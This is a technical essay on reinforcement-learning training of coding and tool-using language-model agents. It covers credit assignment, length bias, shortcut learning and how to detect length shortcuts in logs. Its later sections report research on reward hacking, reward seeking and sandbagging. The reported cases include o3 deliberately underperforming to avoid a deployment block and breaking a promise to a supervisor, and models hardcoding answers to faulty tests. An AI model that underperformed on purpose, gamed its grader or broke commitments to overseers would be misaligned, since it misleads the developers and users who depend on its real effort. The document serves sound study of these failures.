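They tested this by training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer received a reward of $-0.5$. The loss fell as responses grew longer. This fits their account but is weak evidence that the falling loss caused the growth, because with a constant reward the formula gives longer responses a lower loss whatever made them longer. The effect also depends on an inaccurate value function. If that function had learned to predict $-0.5$ before the end, $R$ would be zero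 and the update would not push the final token's probability up or down.

The effect of fading credit is clearer for an agent. With $\lambda$ at 0.95 per token, an action 100 tokens before the end gets about 0.6% of the final surprise $R$. When a quick patch passes, the submit command gets full credit. A decision to reproduce the crash, made thousands of tokens before a successful repair, gets almost none unless the value function's estimate of success rises soon after it. Without that rise, training does little to reinforce the early steps of long repairs.

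Setting $\lambda$ to 1 stops the fading, but Fatemi and colleagues calculate that errors in the value function then add up in proportion to length. They warn that this makes training noisy and may favour short responses regardless of correctness. They instead keep $\lambda$ below 1 and choose the training problems to suit it. They train first on hard problems, then on problems that the model solves at least occasionally, and report that the second phase shortened the reasoning while maintaining or improving accuracy. If their analysis is right, the same algorithm can lengthen responses on problems that a model mostly fails and shorten them on problems that it mostly solves, even if the extra work is equally useful on both.

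### One score for every action

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, which does not by itself create a bias. If opening a certain file makes no difference to the outcome, the credit it gets in successful attempts cancels the blame it gets in failed ones, averaged over enough attempts. But Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACE* that the gradient gets noisier as attempts get longer. More actions then share a score that only a few of them may have affected.

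Much of that noise remains when the group is small. Suppose a group contains five quick guesses, each with a 10% chance of passing, and five full repairs, each with a 40% chance. The guesses will pass more often than the repairs in about 6% of such groups, and equally often in another 16%. Over many groups, these errors average out as long as the agent keeps trying both approaches.

The errors last longer once one approach becomes rare. If an unlucky series of updates reduces full repairs to 5% of attempts, about 60% of groups of ten will contain no repair, and at 1%, about 90% will contain none. These groups provide no comparison between guessing and repairing. A chance error in favour of guessing therefore reduces the evidence that could correct it, even though the average update at each step still points in the right direction.

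### Tool calls in failed attempts

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines how shared advantages affect tool use in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems with a multi-turn version of GRPO. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The tool-using model kept calling tools about as often as before, but a smaller share of the calls ran successfully.

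The paper traces the decline to the total advantage that a group assigns to the tokens in its tool calls. Its version of GRPO counts each attempt's reward once per turn when calculating the mean and standard deviation. Let $M$ be the number of turns in the group and $\mu$ the share of them in correct attempts. Then $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, and every token has an advantage of $(1-\mu)/\sigma$ in a correct attempt and $-\mu/\sigma$ in an incorrect one. If correct attempts average $m^+$ tool tokens per turn and incorrect ones $m^-$, the total is

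$$M\mu\,m^+\,\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma} - M(1-\mu)\,m^-\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma} = M\sigma\,(m^+ - m^-).$$

The total is negative exactly when incorrect attempts have more tool tokens per turn. Suppose six correct attempts last 4 turns each and four incorrect ones last 6 turns each, so each group has 24 turns in total. The advantages are $+1$ and $-1$. With 50 tool tokens per turn in the correct attempts and 80 in the incorrect ones, the total is $-720$, even though most attempts succeeded. With 50 in both, the total is zero even though each incorrect attempt contains more calls, so more calls in failed attempts are not enough to make the total negative under this rule.

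Failed calls add to the problem because the model tends to try again. In the paper's data, another tool call was more likely after a failed call than after a successful one, and retries were more common in incorrect attempts for all four models examined. If the final answer is wrong, every retry gets the same negative advantage, including one that fixes the earlier error.

However, a negative total does not prove that the update discourages tool use. In the misread-message example, suppose the agent makes one call in each of the five attempts where it understands the message and three in each of the five where it misreads it. Four of the first group and one of the second succeed. With plain GRPO, every success has an advantage of $+1$ and every failure $-1$. Summed over calls, the advantages come to $+3$ in the first group and $-9$ in the second, for a total of $-6$. But if the attempts with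 a misread message would always fail without their calls, the calls raise their chance of success from zero to 20%. The exact gradient would favour these calls because it compares calling with not calling at the same history. The total mixes that comparison with the effect of the earlier misreading.

The evidence on length weighting has a similar weakness. The paper's version of GRPO averages over all tokens in a batch, so long attempts have more influence than short ones. In 73.6% of batches, the total tool credit was negative with this average and positive when every attempt was weighted equally. But equal weighting requires dividing each attempt by its own length, which introduces the bias described above, and the average over all tokens is closer to the exact gradient. The sign changes show how much the total depends on the weighting, but they aren't evidence that equal weighting is more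 accurate.

The paper's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), has three parts. One part applies when the average advantage of tool tokens is negative, and adds the same amount to each token's advantage to raise the average to zero. In the example with a total of $-720$, there are 3,120 tool tokens, so each gets an extra 0.23. Tool tokens then have an advantage of 1.23 in correct attempts and $-0.77$ in incorrect ones, so the difference between the two is unchanged. But unlike an ordinary baseline, the added amount depends on the action, so by design it favours tool calls, even in a model that already makes too many.

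Another part compares attempts that used a tool with attempts that answered directly. For each problem, it calculates

$$U = \frac{n}{n+\eta}\,\bigl(\bar R_{\text{tool}} - \bar R_{\text{direct}}\bigr),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward of each kind, $n$ is the number of attempts in the smaller set and $\eta$ controls how far small sets reduce the correction. TACA adds $U$ to the advantage of the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from those that open a direct answer. This is close to the causal comparison if the model chooses between the two at the start. If it reasons first, a mistake in that reasoning could influence both the choice and the result. The comparison also doesn't address when to stop after the first call.

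The third part stores tool calls from correct attempts and trains the model to reproduce them in their original contexts. Because it doesn't train the model to copy the decision to stop, it should not reinforce a habit of finishing early.

TACA raised average accuracy on six reasoning tests by 4.61 percentage points over the original method for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and by 3.61 points for one with 3 billion. The smaller model's success rate on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. Tool calls also continued to run more reliably during training. The combination helped, but the added preference for tool calls and the copied examples could help even if negative total credit did not cause the decline. Under the original method, the model kept calling tools but the calls got worse, which is a different fault from giving up on tools.

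### Credit for each turn in TRACE

Tao and colleagues give each turn its own score, so a useful search can earn credit even if the attempt later fails. Their method, TRACE, uses a fixed copy of the starting model to measure how predictable the correct answer is after each tool call. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability of the correct answer's tokens after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. A smaller $d_k$ means that the evidence collected so far makes the answer easier to predict. The credit for the next call is

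$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

If a search reduces $d$ from 4 to 2, it earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A repeated search that leaves $d$ at 2 earns nothing, and a misleading one that raises $d$ receives negative credit. The credits over an attempt add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, where $T$ is the number of calls, so the agent cannot increase the total by adding pointless calls.

Because a search may return only links that the agent opens later, TRACE also shares credit across several neighbouring turns. This gives credit to useful preparation but guards less precisely against pointless calls. TRACE then combines each turn's credit with the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer.

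On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed collection of documents, training with TRACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are relative to the models before this training, so they don't isolate the effect of scoring individual turns. Tao and colleagues also report that learning started earlier and converged faster.

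TRACE penalizes a good early search less for a later mistake, but some length bias remains because its objective still divides each attempt's contribution by the number of tokens the agent wrote. TRACE also needs a known answer whose probability a model can measure. For the coding agent, many patches may be correct, and a half-finished repair may not make any particular one easier to predict.

### The Price equation for trajectory length

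An equation from evolutionary biology connects any such update to the change in average length. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ be the policy before and after the update. For a trajectory $\tau$, the weight

$$\omega(\tau) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)}$$

is the factor by which its probability has changed. Let $\ell(\tau)$ be its length. Averaging over the old policy's trajectories, the change in mean length is

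$$\Delta L = \mathbb{E}[\omega\ell] - \mathbb{E}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}[\omega\ell] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega,\ell).$$

The second step uses the fact that the weights average to 1, which holds because the new probabilities must sum to 1. It also assumes that the old policy could have produced every trajectory the new one can.

This is the Price equation for a fixed trait. Biologists usually treat the equation as a description of how selection and other factors change a trait's average value, as Mann explains in *The Price Equation Since Price*. The full version has another term for changes in the trait itself, such as when offspring differ from their parents. That term is zero for length, because a 20-turn trajectory has 20 turns whichever version of the agent produced it.

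For the group with four 5-turn successes and six 20-turn failures, the average length is 14 turns and the GRPO advantages are about $+1.22$ and $-0.82$. Suppose a small update changes each trajectory's probability in proportion to its advantage, multiplying the probability of each success by 1.3 and each failure by 0.8. The share of 5-turn attempts then rises from 40% to 52%, and the average length falls to $0.52 \times 5 + 0.48 \times 20 = 12.2$ turns. This change of $-1.8$ turns equals the covariance between the multipliers and length. In this simple model, the update shortens attempts because advantage and length are negatively correlated, whether or not length affects the outcome.

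This is consistent with the exact gradient. The simple model raises or lowers the probability of whole trajectories. The exact gradient for an agent acts on the individual choices within them, so it can reinforce a good choice at turn 3 without making submission at turn 5 more likely. The average length may fall in either case.

The Price equation is also an identity, so it holds for every update that meets its assumptions, including a harmful one. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), a theoretical paper on selection processes, describes the equation as accounting, not as a separate law of how weights or traits evolve. The equation can measure how an update changed the average, but explaining why the weights took their values requires knowing the rewards, the data and the training algorithm.

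### Traits that spread because they accompany success

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) use the Price equation to study traits that the reward doesn't explicitly target. They call such a trait a hitchhiker if it becomes more or less common because training changes the probability of the responses that contain it.

The first test used a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on an action's quality. Some actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. GRPO made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The Price equation reproduced these changes almost exactly, as expected, because it is an identity and every probability was known.

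The trait could spread in this test because each action fixed both the trait and the level of quality, so the policy could not choose them separately. Length can spread in the same way when an early choice determines both the outcome and the number of turns that follow. A decision to stop is easier to separate from earlier choices, because the agent can take the same good early steps and then either submit or run the tests.

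The second test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt contained a hint from a supposed user, such as a suggestion to choose D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Soubki and colleagues trained separate models with hints that were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and one model without hints. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question. They repeated each condition three times.

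The test of how much the models followed hints used 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. It compared how often a model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer and when the hint suggested another. Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The Price estimates, calculated from responses sampled before each update and their probabilities afterwards, closely matched the measured changes.

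This result is stronger evidence that a model can learn a bad rule than that a trait with no effect on reward can spread. In training, the hints were right 50% of the time on four-option questions, so following them earned more reward than random guessing and may have earned more than the small model's own arithmetic. An exact gradient would then reinforce following the hints, which does harm when they are wrong. Stopping early could be learned the same way if quick answers really earn more reward in training but don't work better in use.

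In the behavioral selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, training selects for a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes its own selection. The Price equation is broader because it also counts traits that accompany such behaviour without causing it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework which is meant to measure the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, rather than rely on verbal arguments about them. The researchers say they have verified it across several training set-ups and models. Separating these pressures would matter for trajectory length because a reward penalty and a faulty weighting of attempts can produce the same drop in length but need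 different fixes.

### Shorter averages without more quitting

Average length can fall simply because an agent makes fewer of the mistakes that lengthen attempts. In the misread-message example, attempts without a misreading took 8 turns and passed 80% of the time, while attempts with one took 20 turns and passed 20% of the time. The table compares two ways training could shorten the agent's attempts. In the last row, the agent gives up at turn 10 after a misreading, before it has a working patch.

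| | Attempts with a misreading | Average length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 14 turns | 50% |
| The agent misreads less often | 10% | 9.2 turns | 74% |
| The agent quits after misreading | 50% | 9 turns | 40% |

The two trained agents have almost the same average attempt length, and the Price equation gives almost the same covariance for both. But the agent that misreads less often is no more likely than before to submit at any given history. It reaches the histories that lead to long attempts less often. An exact gradient could produce this change by making the misreading at turn 3 less likely.

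Both changes can happen together. If the agent misreads the message in 30% of attempts and then quits at turn 15, its average falls from 14 turns to 10.1. Fewer misreadings account for $0.2 \times (20-8) = 2.4$ turns of that fall, and quitting sooner accounts for the other $0.3 \times (20-15) = 1.5$.

The first effect could be large in written reasoning, where incorrect answers are often much longer than correct ones. In Fatemi and colleagues' data, 17% of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers on MATH500 were incorrect, and the average answer was about 4,890 tokens long. If training halved the share of incorrect answers without changing the average length of either kind, the overall average would fall by 14%, to about 4,200 tokens. The actual fall would probably be smaller, because the newly solved problems would tend to be harder than those the model could already solve and need longer answers.

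## Shortcut learning in trained agents, and how it differs from reward hacking

An agent can learn to stop early even if the reward function, the limits and the training update are all sound. It may learn a shortcut, which is a rule that works on the training tasks but fails on others. Even an exact gradient cannot correct a shortcut, because it depends only on the reward on the training tasks.

### The four parts of a shortcut

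A shortcut arises when a feature accompanies success in training, a rule that uses the feature is easy to learn, and the difference between that rule and the one the designers intended shows up only after training, when the agent is deployed.

For the coding agent, the feature could be a passing test. "Submit once a test passes" is easier to learn than "submit once the bug is fully repaired", because the agent can read a test result directly but has to work out what a full repair requires. Suppose the first passing test coincides with a full repair on 98 of 100 training tasks but only 60 of 100 deployment tasks. If more work would have completed the other repairs, always submitting at the first passing test lowers the success rate by 2 percentage points in training and 40 in deployment.

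A penalty per turn can remove even the small loss of reward that comes from skipping checks in training. At 0.01 per turn, three turns of checking subtract 0.03 from the reward and add only 0.02 on average, so the reward rule is then partly responsible for the skipped checks.

A shortcut also differs from a trait that hitchhikes on successful responses, because the agent uses the feature to choose its action.

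### Where the idea comes from

The idea of shortcut learning is older than agents built on language models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used it to connect many separate failures of neural networks. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same source as the training data but fail on data that differs systematically. An ordinary test on held-out examples therefore cannot reveal a shortcut. In the paper's simplest example, a network told stars from moons by their position in the image, because each shape always appeared in the same two corners. What is easy to learn depends on the model as well as the data. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes less use of position.

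*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar failure in agents. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

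The success rate alone could have hidden this failure, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

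A few exceptions in training can be enough to prevent the shortcut, but the amount of variety needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins throughout the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using location as a guide until its goal could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

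### Why agents are a special case

A classifier makes one prediction per example, so a shortcut eventually produces a wrong label. An agent makes many choices before it receives a score, and a shortcut can determine one of them without changing the result. If an agent searches the web for no reason, ignores what it finds and answers correctly, it still receives the full outcome reward.

An agent also produces its own training data. A classifier is trained on the same exceptions in every pass through its dataset, whatever it predicts. The coding agent has to continue working to get evidence that continuing helps. Suppose it submits after the first passing test 99% of the time, and this is a mistake on 2% of tasks. Then only one attempt in 5,000 continues on a task where continuing would help, and a round of 3,000 attempts would more likely than not contain no such attempt.

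GRPO makes no correction when every attempt in a group fails, so the training tasks may include exceptions to the shortcut that no longer show up in the agent's attempts.

### Tool calls triggered by irrelevant cues

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested whether agents learn shortcuts for choosing tools. Let $x_c$ be the relevant content of a question, $a$ an added cue and $T_s$ a tool. Their definition has two conditions. The cue must make the agent much more likely to choose the tool, so $\pi_\theta(T_s \mid x_c, a)$ has to be far larger than $\pi_\theta(T_s \mid x_c)$. The tool must also offer no advantage on the question, meaning that

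$$P(R=1 \mid x_c, T_s) \le P(R=1 \mid x_c, T \ne T_s).$$

They measured the first condition by giving the agent each test question with and without the cue and taking the difference in its rate of tool use. Since only the cue differs, question difficulty cannot explain the result. For the second condition, they relied on the type of task instead of measuring each question, reasoning that a mathematics problem rarely needs a web search.

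The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running Python code. In each run, Yang and colleagues added one cue to all the questions of one type. Three cues suggested searching: a label resembling a web index entry, a reference tag, and an instruction to put the final answer inside answer tags. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, for 30 steps with GRPO and rewarded only correct answers.

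The table shows how often models trained with these cues on factual questions later searched the web while solving mathematics problems. The DeepMath problems come from the same source as the training problems, while GSM8K is a separate, easier set.

| Cue | DeepMath, with / without cue | GSM8K, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Web index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
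| Reference tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. In models trained without cues, adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by no more than 1.8 points.

Accuracy was a poor measure of how strongly each cue triggered the shortcut. On GSM8K, the web index label caused the largest increase in searching but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The answer-tag instruction caused a much smaller increase in searching, yet accuracy was 81.6% with it and 93.4% without it.

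Yang and colleagues also added cues that suggested code, such as a Python notebook header, to the mathematics problems in training. These cues raised the use of Python on factual questions by at most 5.2 points, about as much as they did in some models trained without cues. The researchers attribute the difference to competence, arguing that an agent associates a cue with a tool only after it has learned to use that tool well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

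The match between cue and tool also mattered. Adding the code cues to the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points. The evidence that competence matters is weaker because it comes from comparing a search task the model learned with a Python task it did not, so some other difference between the two tools could explain the result.

The shortcut also depended on how reliable the cue was. With the answer-tag instruction as the cue, searches on DeepMath increased by 21.7 points when every training question with the cue was a search question, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. Yang and colleagues describe this as a threshold, but they trained each model only once, so its exact position is uncertain. The shortcut persisted even when 20% of the questions with the cue were exceptions, far more than the 2% that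 made a large difference in CoinRun.

Their remedy uses another language model to judge whether each tool call is necessary and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary one. The search rate on mathematics problems fell to between 0.0% and 0.3%, with or without the cue, and accuracy generally stayed the same or improved. These problems rarely need a search, so the result does not show whether the model would still search when it needed to.

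The same remedy could encourage a coding agent to stop early. It penalizes unnecessary calls but not missing ones, and the judge's instructions classify double-checking as unnecessary. An agent that runs tests twice before submitting a correct patch could then lose the whole reward.

### Cues that could trigger stopping

The cues in this experiment were irrelevant by design, but those that might lead an agent to stop usually carry some real information, which makes a shortcut harder to identify. For example, an agent should count a passing test as evidence that a patch works, but it would be a mistake to treat that evidence as sufficient.

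A definition for stopping can build on the one for tools. Take a history $h$ where continuing is worthwhile, so $C(h) - S(h) > c$, and add a cue $a$ that changes neither chance of success. The agent has a stopping shortcut if

$$\pi_\theta(\text{submit} \mid h, a) > \pi_\theta(\text{submit} \mid h)$$

because the cue accompanied success in training. For example, adding a trivial test that always passes should not make the coding agent more likely to submit.

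The agent could also learn to use the number of turns taken as a cue to submit. In training, most attempts still running at turn 40 may be on tasks the agent cannot solve, so submitting then loses little reward. But on a larger project, the agent may be halfway through a sound repair at turn 40.

An early error could work in the same way. If failed installations in training usually came from broken environments in which no patch could pass, the agent would lose little by giving up after a failed installation. In deployment, the installation may fail because of a missing package that a single command would install.

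If the system scores unfinished attempts as failures, an agent has good reason to submit when its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) is nearly full. But the agent might learn to submit after a particular amount of text, such as 100,000 tokens, instead of when little space remains. It would then stop too soon in a system with a larger window.

### Five explanations for an unfinished patch

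Shortcut learning, reward hacking, reward seeking, deliberate underperformance and inability could each explain why an agent leaves a patch unfinished. More than one can apply to the same agent, because some of these terms describe how the agent earns its score and others describe why it acts.

An agent that has learned a shortcut follows a rule that produces the intended result in training but fails when the feature it relies on no longer predicts success. The grader may be correct throughout. In reward hacking, the agent has learned behaviour that earns a high score without the intended result, even in training, because the grader accepts results that fall short of it. More varied tasks can expose a shortcut, but they do not stop reward hacking if the same flawed grader scores them.

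*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a program that scores training attempts, an evaluation or a monitor in deployment. A model does not count as reward-seeking merely because it gets high rewards.

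Their shorter article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that neither reward seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model might habitually mark difficult tests to be skipped without reasoning about rewards. Another might reason about its grader and conclude that honest work earns the best score.

Sandbagging is when an agent deliberately underperforms because of what it expects a good result to lead to. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) describes a test in which a model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. OpenAI's o3 took the misaligned action in 1.7% of samples after a capabilities-focused stage of training, and the deployed version did so in 10.8%.

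An agent is simply unable to do a task if continuing would not raise its chance of success enough to justify the effort, and if no change in its instructions, incentives or beliefs would alter this. The second condition rules out deliberate underperformance, since an agent that is failing on purpose would also fail if someone merely made it continue.

### Four agents with the same patch

Four coding agents might each submit the same patch for the date bug at turn 5. The patch stops the crash but leaves the settings code broken. The first agent submits because a test has passed. The second believes that the hidden tests check only for the crash. The third could finish the repair but holds back because it expects a good score to block its deployment. The fourth cannot work out how the settings code functions.

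Their trajectories could contain exactly the same actions. The table gives the response that each explanation predicts if someone changes the conditions.

| Reason for submitting | A trivial test passes at turn 2 | The agent comes to believe the grader checks the settings | A good score no longer blocks deployment | The agent must work for 15 more turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test has passed | Submits sooner | No change | No change | Often completes the repair |
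| Beliefs about the grader | No change | Continues | No change | Depends on what it believes the extra work earns |
| Deliberate underperformance | No change | No change | Completes the repair | Leaves the repair unfinished |
| Inability | No change | May continue, but fails | No change | Fails |

Reward hacking depends on the grader as well as the agent, so the same four agents can illustrate it. If the hidden tests check only for the crash, all four patches receive full reward. The agent that reacts to passing tests may then be hacking out of habit, while the one that acts on its beliefs about the grader is hacking knowingly. The agent that lacks the ability is lucky, and the deliberate underperformer gets a high score despite trying to avoid one.

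Changing only an agent's beliefs about the grader is difficult. If the prompt says that the grader checks the settings, the agent may suspect a test. It may also conclude that users want the settings repaired, in which case a conscientious agent would continue too.

Højmark and colleagues address both problems by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a behaviour $f$ and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is

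$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader opposes } f).$$

For the coding agent, $f$ could be the act of submitting as soon as it fixes the crash. If one copy did so in 80% of attempts and the other in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. An agent that served its users would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to o3 training checkpoints that had received no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for a coding task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Here reward seeking pushed the model towards finishing the task, so whether it would make an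 agent stop early depends on what the agent believes the grader rewards.

The method has weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues tested it on three models, each trained to please a different party (the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership). It identified the right party for all three on short Python tasks, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The o3 results also come from a single training run, and training on the documents may have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader.

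### Whether the categories are distinct in practice

Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between shortcut learning and reward hacking. Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning in which the shortcut lies in the reward function. One of their examples is an algorithm that paused Tetris to avoid losing. On this view, the unfinished patch is a shortcut whether it exploits a weak grader or a coincidence in the training tasks. Langosco and colleagues focus on agents that learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, which is a reason to distinguish the two. A better grader would not have helped the CoinRun agent, because its grader already rewarded the intended goal.

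Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* classes habits such as hardcoding the answers to faulty tests as reward hacking and treats them separately from motives such as seeking reward. The article suggests that such habits are less dangerous, partly because they are less likely to persist in unfamiliar conditions. It also describes the boundaries between motives as blurry, and some motives lead to identical behaviour in training. For example, when the only reward comes at the end, an agent that wants the highest reward for the whole attempt acts the same as one that wants the highest return on each action.

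Experiments suggest that reward hacking and reward seeking often occur together, though not to the same degree. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. They acknowledge that the boundary of reward seeking "is not sharp", because models can be aware of their situation to different degrees.

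Reading a model's written reasoning may not settle the question. OpenAI found that it was often unclear from this reasoning why a model took a misaligned action, and that one model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that, as a cautious default, researchers not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain its behaviour. For the agent that submits at turn 5, the default is to assume that it reacts to a simple cue unless tests support another explanation. Tests did support another explanation for the late version of o3, because changing what it believed about the grader changed how often it broke its promise.

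The distinctions are useful even if an agent fits several categories, because the remedies differ. Training on tasks where the repair is often unfinished when a test passes can weaken a shortcut of stopping at that point, provided some attempts continue past it. A stricter grader removes the reward for a hack. Neither remedy reliably removes reward seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward can score as well as one that does what its developers intended, as Højmark and colleagues point out.

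## How to detect a length shortcut in recorded trajectories

Comparing attempts already in the log is the easiest way to tell whether a coding agent that submits at turn 5 is efficient or giving up. Experiments that change when an attempt ends give stronger evidence, but they take more work and require a saved copy of the agent's environment.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

A useful log records the task, the number of turns, the result, the limits in force and how each attempt ended. Limits differ between agents. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) notes that RepairAgent stops after 40 iterations, while OpenHands can take 100. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) gives three reasons why agents with shorter trajectories might succeed more often. The software that runs the agent may force it to stop early, may search more efficiently, or may allow few turns.

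The first step is to plot success against length separately for each task, then group the tasks into bands of difficulty. An early version of the agent provides a convenient measure of difficulty, because its success rate on each task stays fixed during training. Attempts cut off by the length limit need their own symbol on the plot. Suppose that of 20 long attempts at a task, 6 succeed, 6 fail and 8 hit the limit. Without the limit, the success rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%. If short attempts at the same task succeed 50% of the time, the plot doesn't show whether short or long attempts succeed more often.

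A pooled regression fits one line through the attempts at all tasks. Its slope is a weighted average of two others:

$$\beta_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\beta_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\beta_{\text{between}}.$$

The slope $\beta_{\text{within}}$ compares attempts at the same task, $\beta_{\text{between}}$ compares the averages of different tasks, and $w$ is the share of the variation in length that occurs within tasks. Suppose each extra turn within a task goes with a 1-point higher success rate, but tasks that average one turn longer have a 2-point lower success rate. If $w = 0.2$, the pooled slope is $0.2(1) + 0.8(-2) = -1.4$ points per turn, a sign reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

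Mehtiyev and Assunção found that all 19 of their agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved. Based on lengths pooled across tasks, *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* suggested that stopping early could save computation on attempts that would fail. Pooled lengths can't identify those attempts, because a long attempt may be on a hard task that the agent is about to solve.

The same problem affects programs that predict failure. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) examined 147,002 attempts by coding agents and tested whether the early steps revealed which would fail. Among attempts at the same task, the predictions were close to chance. Some learned stopping rules still beat random restarts by up to 1.98 percentage points, but they did so by choosing which tasks to stop, not by recognizing attempts that were going badly. Gill and colleagues separated successes from failures at the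 same task well, but they used whole attempts and compared them with other attempts at that task. The evidence may appear late in an attempt, though the two studies also used different tasks and methods.

Comparisons within tasks require many attempts. When Shen and colleagues ran an agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, only 45 tasks had both successes and failures to compare, mainly because the agent solved 77 tasks every time.

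Even these comparisons can't show whether length causes failure or the reverse. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) studies coding agents that fail after reaching the right code. This kind of failure made up 63.7% of cases in the longest quarter of its trajectories and 21.7% in the shortest. Almost all of the increase came from agents that made one confused edit after another. The share that wrote a nearly correct fix and then spoiled it stayed at 10% to 11% at every length. The paper suggests that confusion made the trajectories longer, but notes that its data can't establish the direction of causation.

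### The chance of stopping at each turn

Average length depends on both how often an agent chooses to stop and which situations it gets into. The stopping rate separates these two factors by measuring the share of attempts still running at a given turn that the agent then chooses to end, which statisticians call a hazard. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) studies agents that can take a small reward now or wait for a larger one, and measures the chance that an agent takes the small reward at each minute, given that it has waited until then.

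If $n_t$ attempts are running at the start of turn $t$ and the agent ends $d_t$ of them at that turn, the stopping rate and the share of attempts that continue past turn $t$ are

$$q_t = \frac{d_t}{n_t}, \qquad G(t) = \prod_{s \le t}(1-q_s).$$

A truncated attempt counts in $n_t$ until the limit cuts it off, but never in $d_t$. Suppose 100 attempts reach turn 20, where the agent submits 10 of them and the limit cuts off the other 90. The stopping rate is 10%, but it would be 100% if every ending counted as a decision to stop.

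*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method for agents that can end an episode at any of 20 steps, and treats episodes that the agent never ends as censored. It also reports the area under the curve $G(t)$ up to the limit, which is the average number of those 20 steps that pass before the agent ends the episode. This is easier to compare between agents than average length, which depends on how many attempts each limit cuts off.

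The method assumes that truncation is unrelated to how an attempt is going. A fixed turn limit meets this condition, but a token limit may not. If failing attempts print long error messages, they run out of tokens sooner, and the remaining attempts are no longer a representative sample.

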